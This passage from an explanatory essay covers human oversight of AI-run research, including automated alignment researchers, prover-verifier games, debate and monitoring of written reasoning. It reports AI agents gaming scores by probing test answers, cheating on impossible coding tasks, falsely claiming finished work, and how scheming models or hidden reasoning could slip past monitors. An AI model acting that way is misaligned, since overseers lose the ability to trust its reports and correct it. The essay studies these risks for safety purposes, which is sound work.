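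Heidari and Mohseni accept that money spent on explaining results that already work is not available for finding new ones. The objection about slowing progress is therefore weak against labels, which add only a sentence or two to each paper, but stronger against paying for explanations. How much to spend depends partly on how often unexplained results fail outside the cases that people have tested. Labels would help researchers find this out by letting them later compare the failure rates of results that people understood with those that nobody did.

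## What does human oversight lose when AI research cannot be translated?

Labels can show scientists which results nobody understands, but someone still has to supervise the AI systems that produce them. Oversight is people's ability to judge, correct and direct an AI system's work. It involves four tasks: choosing what to study next, foreseeing what a finding makes possible, detecting errors and deceit, and deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. Checks that need no explanation, such as Lean proofs and clinical trials, help mainly with detecting errors.

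### Four tasks of oversight

A scientist who knows why a result holds can guess where else the same reason applies, and so what to study next. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that interpretable theories let people form new hypotheses by analogy and connect findings across disciplines. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, expect AI to do much of the extending and recombining of what scientists already know, and people to decide which possibilities matter. But people can't decide that well if they can't follow what the AI has found. Shalyt and colleagues point out that people might not even notice a major discovery. They suggest looking for one by measuring how far an AI system has compressed its predictions. People could learn from this that something important had happened, but not what it was.

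The discovery of nuclear fission shows how explanation helps people foresee consequences. In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The result puzzled chemists until Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split and released a great deal of energy. Within weeks, physicists were asking whether each split also released neutrons that could split more nuclei, which would make a bomb possible. If nobody can explain a finding, people may not learn what else it can do until somebody tries it. Jimenez and colleagues recommend testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities before release, but testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. Explanation also carries a risk, because it helps anyone who wants to build the bomb.

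Explanations also let people find errors that their tests miss, as with the pneumonia model. Explanations matter more if an AI system is trying to deceive people, because the system can choose outputs that pass the tests it knows about.

Legal responsibility depends less on explanation, as the FDA's warning letter to the drug manufacturer showed. But people also hold one another responsible to prevent the next failure, and for that they need to know which decision caused the last one. Jimenez and colleagues want AI-run experiments to have clear limits, records of every action and points where a person must approve the next step. The records would show who approved a step, but if nobody could follow the reasoning behind the step, that person had no real chance of stopping a mistake.

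### When the observer stops learning

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define precisely what it means for people to keep up with a system that goes on making discoveries. They call a system open-ended, from the point of view of a particular observer, if its outputs are both novel and learnable. The outputs might be proofs or aircraft designs. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting output number *T* after seeing the first *t* outputs, and let E stand for the average. The system is *novel* if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later output *T*′ that is harder to predict:

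E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

It is *learnable* if seeing more outputs always helps, so that whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

Suppose an engineer who has seen *t* designs predicts design *T* with an error of *T* − *t*. After ten designs, her error is 10 for the 20th and 20 for the 30th, so the system is novel. After 15 designs, her error for the 20th falls to 5, so the system is also learnable. A television that shows random noise soon stops being novel, because the viewer learns that it is all the same kind of noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

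Now suppose the engineer can't learn anything more after the 12th design. Her error in predicting the 20th is 8 after she has seen 12 designs, and still 8 after she has seen 19. The designs keep getting stranger, but studying them no longer helps her predict later ones. Hughes and colleagues conclude that people can then no longer give the system informed guidance, and that the system is no longer open-ended for them. It may still be open-ended for an AI observer with a larger memory, so Hughes and colleagues insist that human observers are the ones who matter for safety. They want designers to build systems that help people keep understanding the output, for example by making it part of the system's goal to teach them.

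Under this definition, an observer can keep learning without being able to explain the system, because the definition measures only prediction and lets the observer choose what to predict. A manager who predicts only an AI system's test scores might keep getting better at it while knowing nothing about the system's methods. Similarly, the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles got better at predicting its moves but had no description of its concepts. So people who stop learning in this sense have lost the ability to oversee the system, but continued learning doesn't show that they still have it.

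### Safety research, where a wrong result can pass every test

When a drug fails, doctors eventually see patients getting worse and can stop using it. People may not get that chance with research on whether an AI system is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to show that the next one is not scheming, meaning that it isn't pursuing a hidden goal. They note that nobody can safely test this by giving the new system a chance to cause a disaster. People have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal about what the system would do in the real world. If they judge wrongly, they could release a dangerous system that had passed every test.

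This could happen even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards them for work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. If an argument relies on concepts that people can't follow, reviewers have no way to find its errors.

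Correct findings can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how the system behaves, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. Reviewers who can't follow the papers are unlikely to notice the shared assumption. AI may make this worse, because copies of one model have the same training and so may have the same blind spots.

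Bowkis and colleagues also cite errors that current models make. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch most errors like these fairly easily, but catching them may become harder as the tasks become more difficult to check.

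### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has tested how well AI systems do safety research when a computer can score the results. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked agents to find ways for a strong model to learn from a weaker one that makes many mistakes. The weak model stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than they are. The score measures how much of the gap between the two models a method closes. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% after training on correct answers, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75.

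Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes a study in which two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which the agents had not used to develop it. But when the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

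The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries, which they could do partly because they understood what the agents had done.

Wen and colleagues say that people can still understand the agents' methods, and that understanding and checking a method takes far less time than inventing it would have. They call a few of the ideas alien, such as selecting training examples partly by whether similar examples, as the strong model represents them, have the same label. This idea is unusual, but a person can state it in a sentence. Wen and colleagues expect that hard-to-verify ideas will eventually appear if developers reward only results, and Anthropic warns that this could create an "alien science".

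In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the work to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train a small model out of it. Each method's score combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero if it failed to improve results on even one of them. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

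Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven of these behaviours. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

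To keep the methods readable, Chen and colleagues required each agent to write a short paper before it saw any results. The paper had to describe the training data and related work and give the reason for the method. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if the two differed or the paper left out something important. This check guards against the kind of mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. However, the monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed the same things the agents did.

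The papers are also an easy test of whether people can follow AI research, because the agents mostly used familiar methods. For example, 98% of their methods for reducing flattery built on one published approach. The methods became more complex during each run, but the more complex methods at a given stage did not reliably score better than the simpler ones. In this research, choosing simpler methods did not seem to sacrifice much performance.

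The experiments give mixed evidence about whether people still need to choose the direction of research. In April, giving each agent a different, vague starting point helped a lot, mainly because it kept the agents from all trying the same thing. In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 that did not, and found that the human ideas did not help. In both studies, though, people chose the problem and how to score it. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents also design the scores, a flaw in one score could spread through all the research that relies on it. And if nobody has yet recognised a kind of bad behaviour, there is no test for it on which agents can improve.

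### Rewarding answers that a weaker checker can follow

Wen and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do research to make their work legible. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment at OpenAI, shows how this might work. The team first rewarded a model only for getting school mathematics problems right. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

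The researchers then trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They rewarded a much larger model, the prover, for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. Before each new round, the verifier learned from the prover's latest attempts to fool it. Over several rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions, although nobody had trained the prover on human judgements. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before training, and they were correct more often, though less often than those of the model trained only for right answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

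The method worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth as much computing as the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. That is a bad sign for people who need to check a system far more capable than they are, although Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have helped. They also used problems with known answers, which researchers don't have for open questions.

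Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if people can tell whether it is right, which they say is possible without an account of how the model reasoned. Their training therefore makes answers easier to check but does not necessarily show how the model reached them.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes avoiding the legibility tax by using two models. One solves the problem in whatever way works best, and the other translates the solution into a form that a verifier can check. The translator has to keep the final answer but not the argument, so it could replace a strange argument with a familiar one. People would then know the answer was right without ever seeing the concept that led to it.

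### Debate and tangled arguments

Another proposal is for two AI systems to debate a claim in front of a human judge. One breaks the claim into smaller claims, and the other challenges one of those. They repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to settle. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument, because an honest opponent will point out any faulty step.

Debate fails if the opponent can't find the false step. A dishonest debater could hide one false step in a 1,000-step argument so well that nobody could find it in a reasonable time. The opponent may be sure something is wrong but unable to say where. The judge then couldn't tell the argument from an honest one with 1,000 correct steps.

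*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the opponent's job from finding the false step to estimating the probability that each step is true. If the opponent gives each of 1,000 independent steps a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so it can doubt the whole argument without knowing which step is wrong. To win, the other debater has to identify and demonstrate an error in the probabilities.

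The guarantee applies only to arguments whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The 1,000-step argument does not qualify, because raising the probability of each step from 99.9% to 99.99% raises that of the whole argument from 37% to about 90%. An honest debater therefore has to find an argument that is less sensitive to such changes, and there may not be one for every true claim. For instance, a long mathematical proof fails if any step fails.

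Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, a co-inventor of debate, doubt that current debate methods can handle a full safety assessment. Such an assessment must combine many uncertain findings that may share assumptions, as the ten papers did, and existing methods have no good way to do this. Some of the smaller questions within the assessment will also still need judgement. For example, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, and experts may disagree.

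### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people another way to detect deceit. Chen and colleagues had a monitor read what their agents wrote while working on 1,601 methods, and confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. One agent noted that its training data did exactly what a benchmark did, then wrote, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern", a plan that nobody could have learned of from its results.

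The 2.4% counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder might leave its plan out of its written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Shalyt and colleagues describe research on models that reason in internal numbers without writing their steps in words. If developers adopt such models widely, people will have much less written reasoning to check.

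Even honest reasoning may leave out too much for people to follow. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), a chain of reasoning can make sense at every point and still skip steps that only a strong model can fill in. Researchers often use a strong model to judge whether reasoning is readable, but that model may fill in the gaps without detecting them. A test with a weaker reader would better show whether people could follow the reasoning.

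### Slowing research to the pace of understanding

If these remedies are not enough, people could slow AI research until they can keep up with it. Tao's suggestion that authors not publish results they can't explain would slow it one paper at a time. The gap is already large. At an hour per paper, one person would need 40 working weeks to read the 1,601 short papers that Chen and colleagues' agents wrote.

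People could read less if an agent condensed the research for them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could periodically write a few papers that capture the findings of a large body of work. The papers' score would depend on how well a second agent, after reading only them, could predict the conclusions of the original work. This would reward papers that are informative to an AI system, so researchers would also need to test whether people learn from them.

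The case for slowing down is strongest when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with releasing a powerful AI system on the basis of AI-written safety research. It is weak for a larger cap set, which a computer can check in moments and which would harm nobody if it were wrong. Medicine is a harder case, because patients can die from a harmful treatment or from a delay in getting a good one.

Slowing down would also do little good if fewer people could understand the results. Jeannot worries that if an AI system can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, institutions will train fewer students, eventually leaving too few experts to evaluate and correct the AI systems. Jimenez and colleagues similarly fear that people will have less reason to acquire expertise. So a slower pace helps only if institutions use the time to train people and pay them to study what AI has found.

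Hector Zenil of King's College London led a review of AI systems that could run the whole cycle of research. In the university's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026), he says people may eventually have to choose between limiting discovery to what humans can understand and letting machines make discoveries that people cannot fully understand. For now, he and his colleagues favour collaboration, in which AI explores possible explanations while people set the goals and judge what the results mean.

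People could let AI research go beyond what they understand in some fields and not in others. But they would have to decide which fields are safe before seeing the results, and an unexplained finding in a seemingly harmless field could turn out to have dangerous uses.
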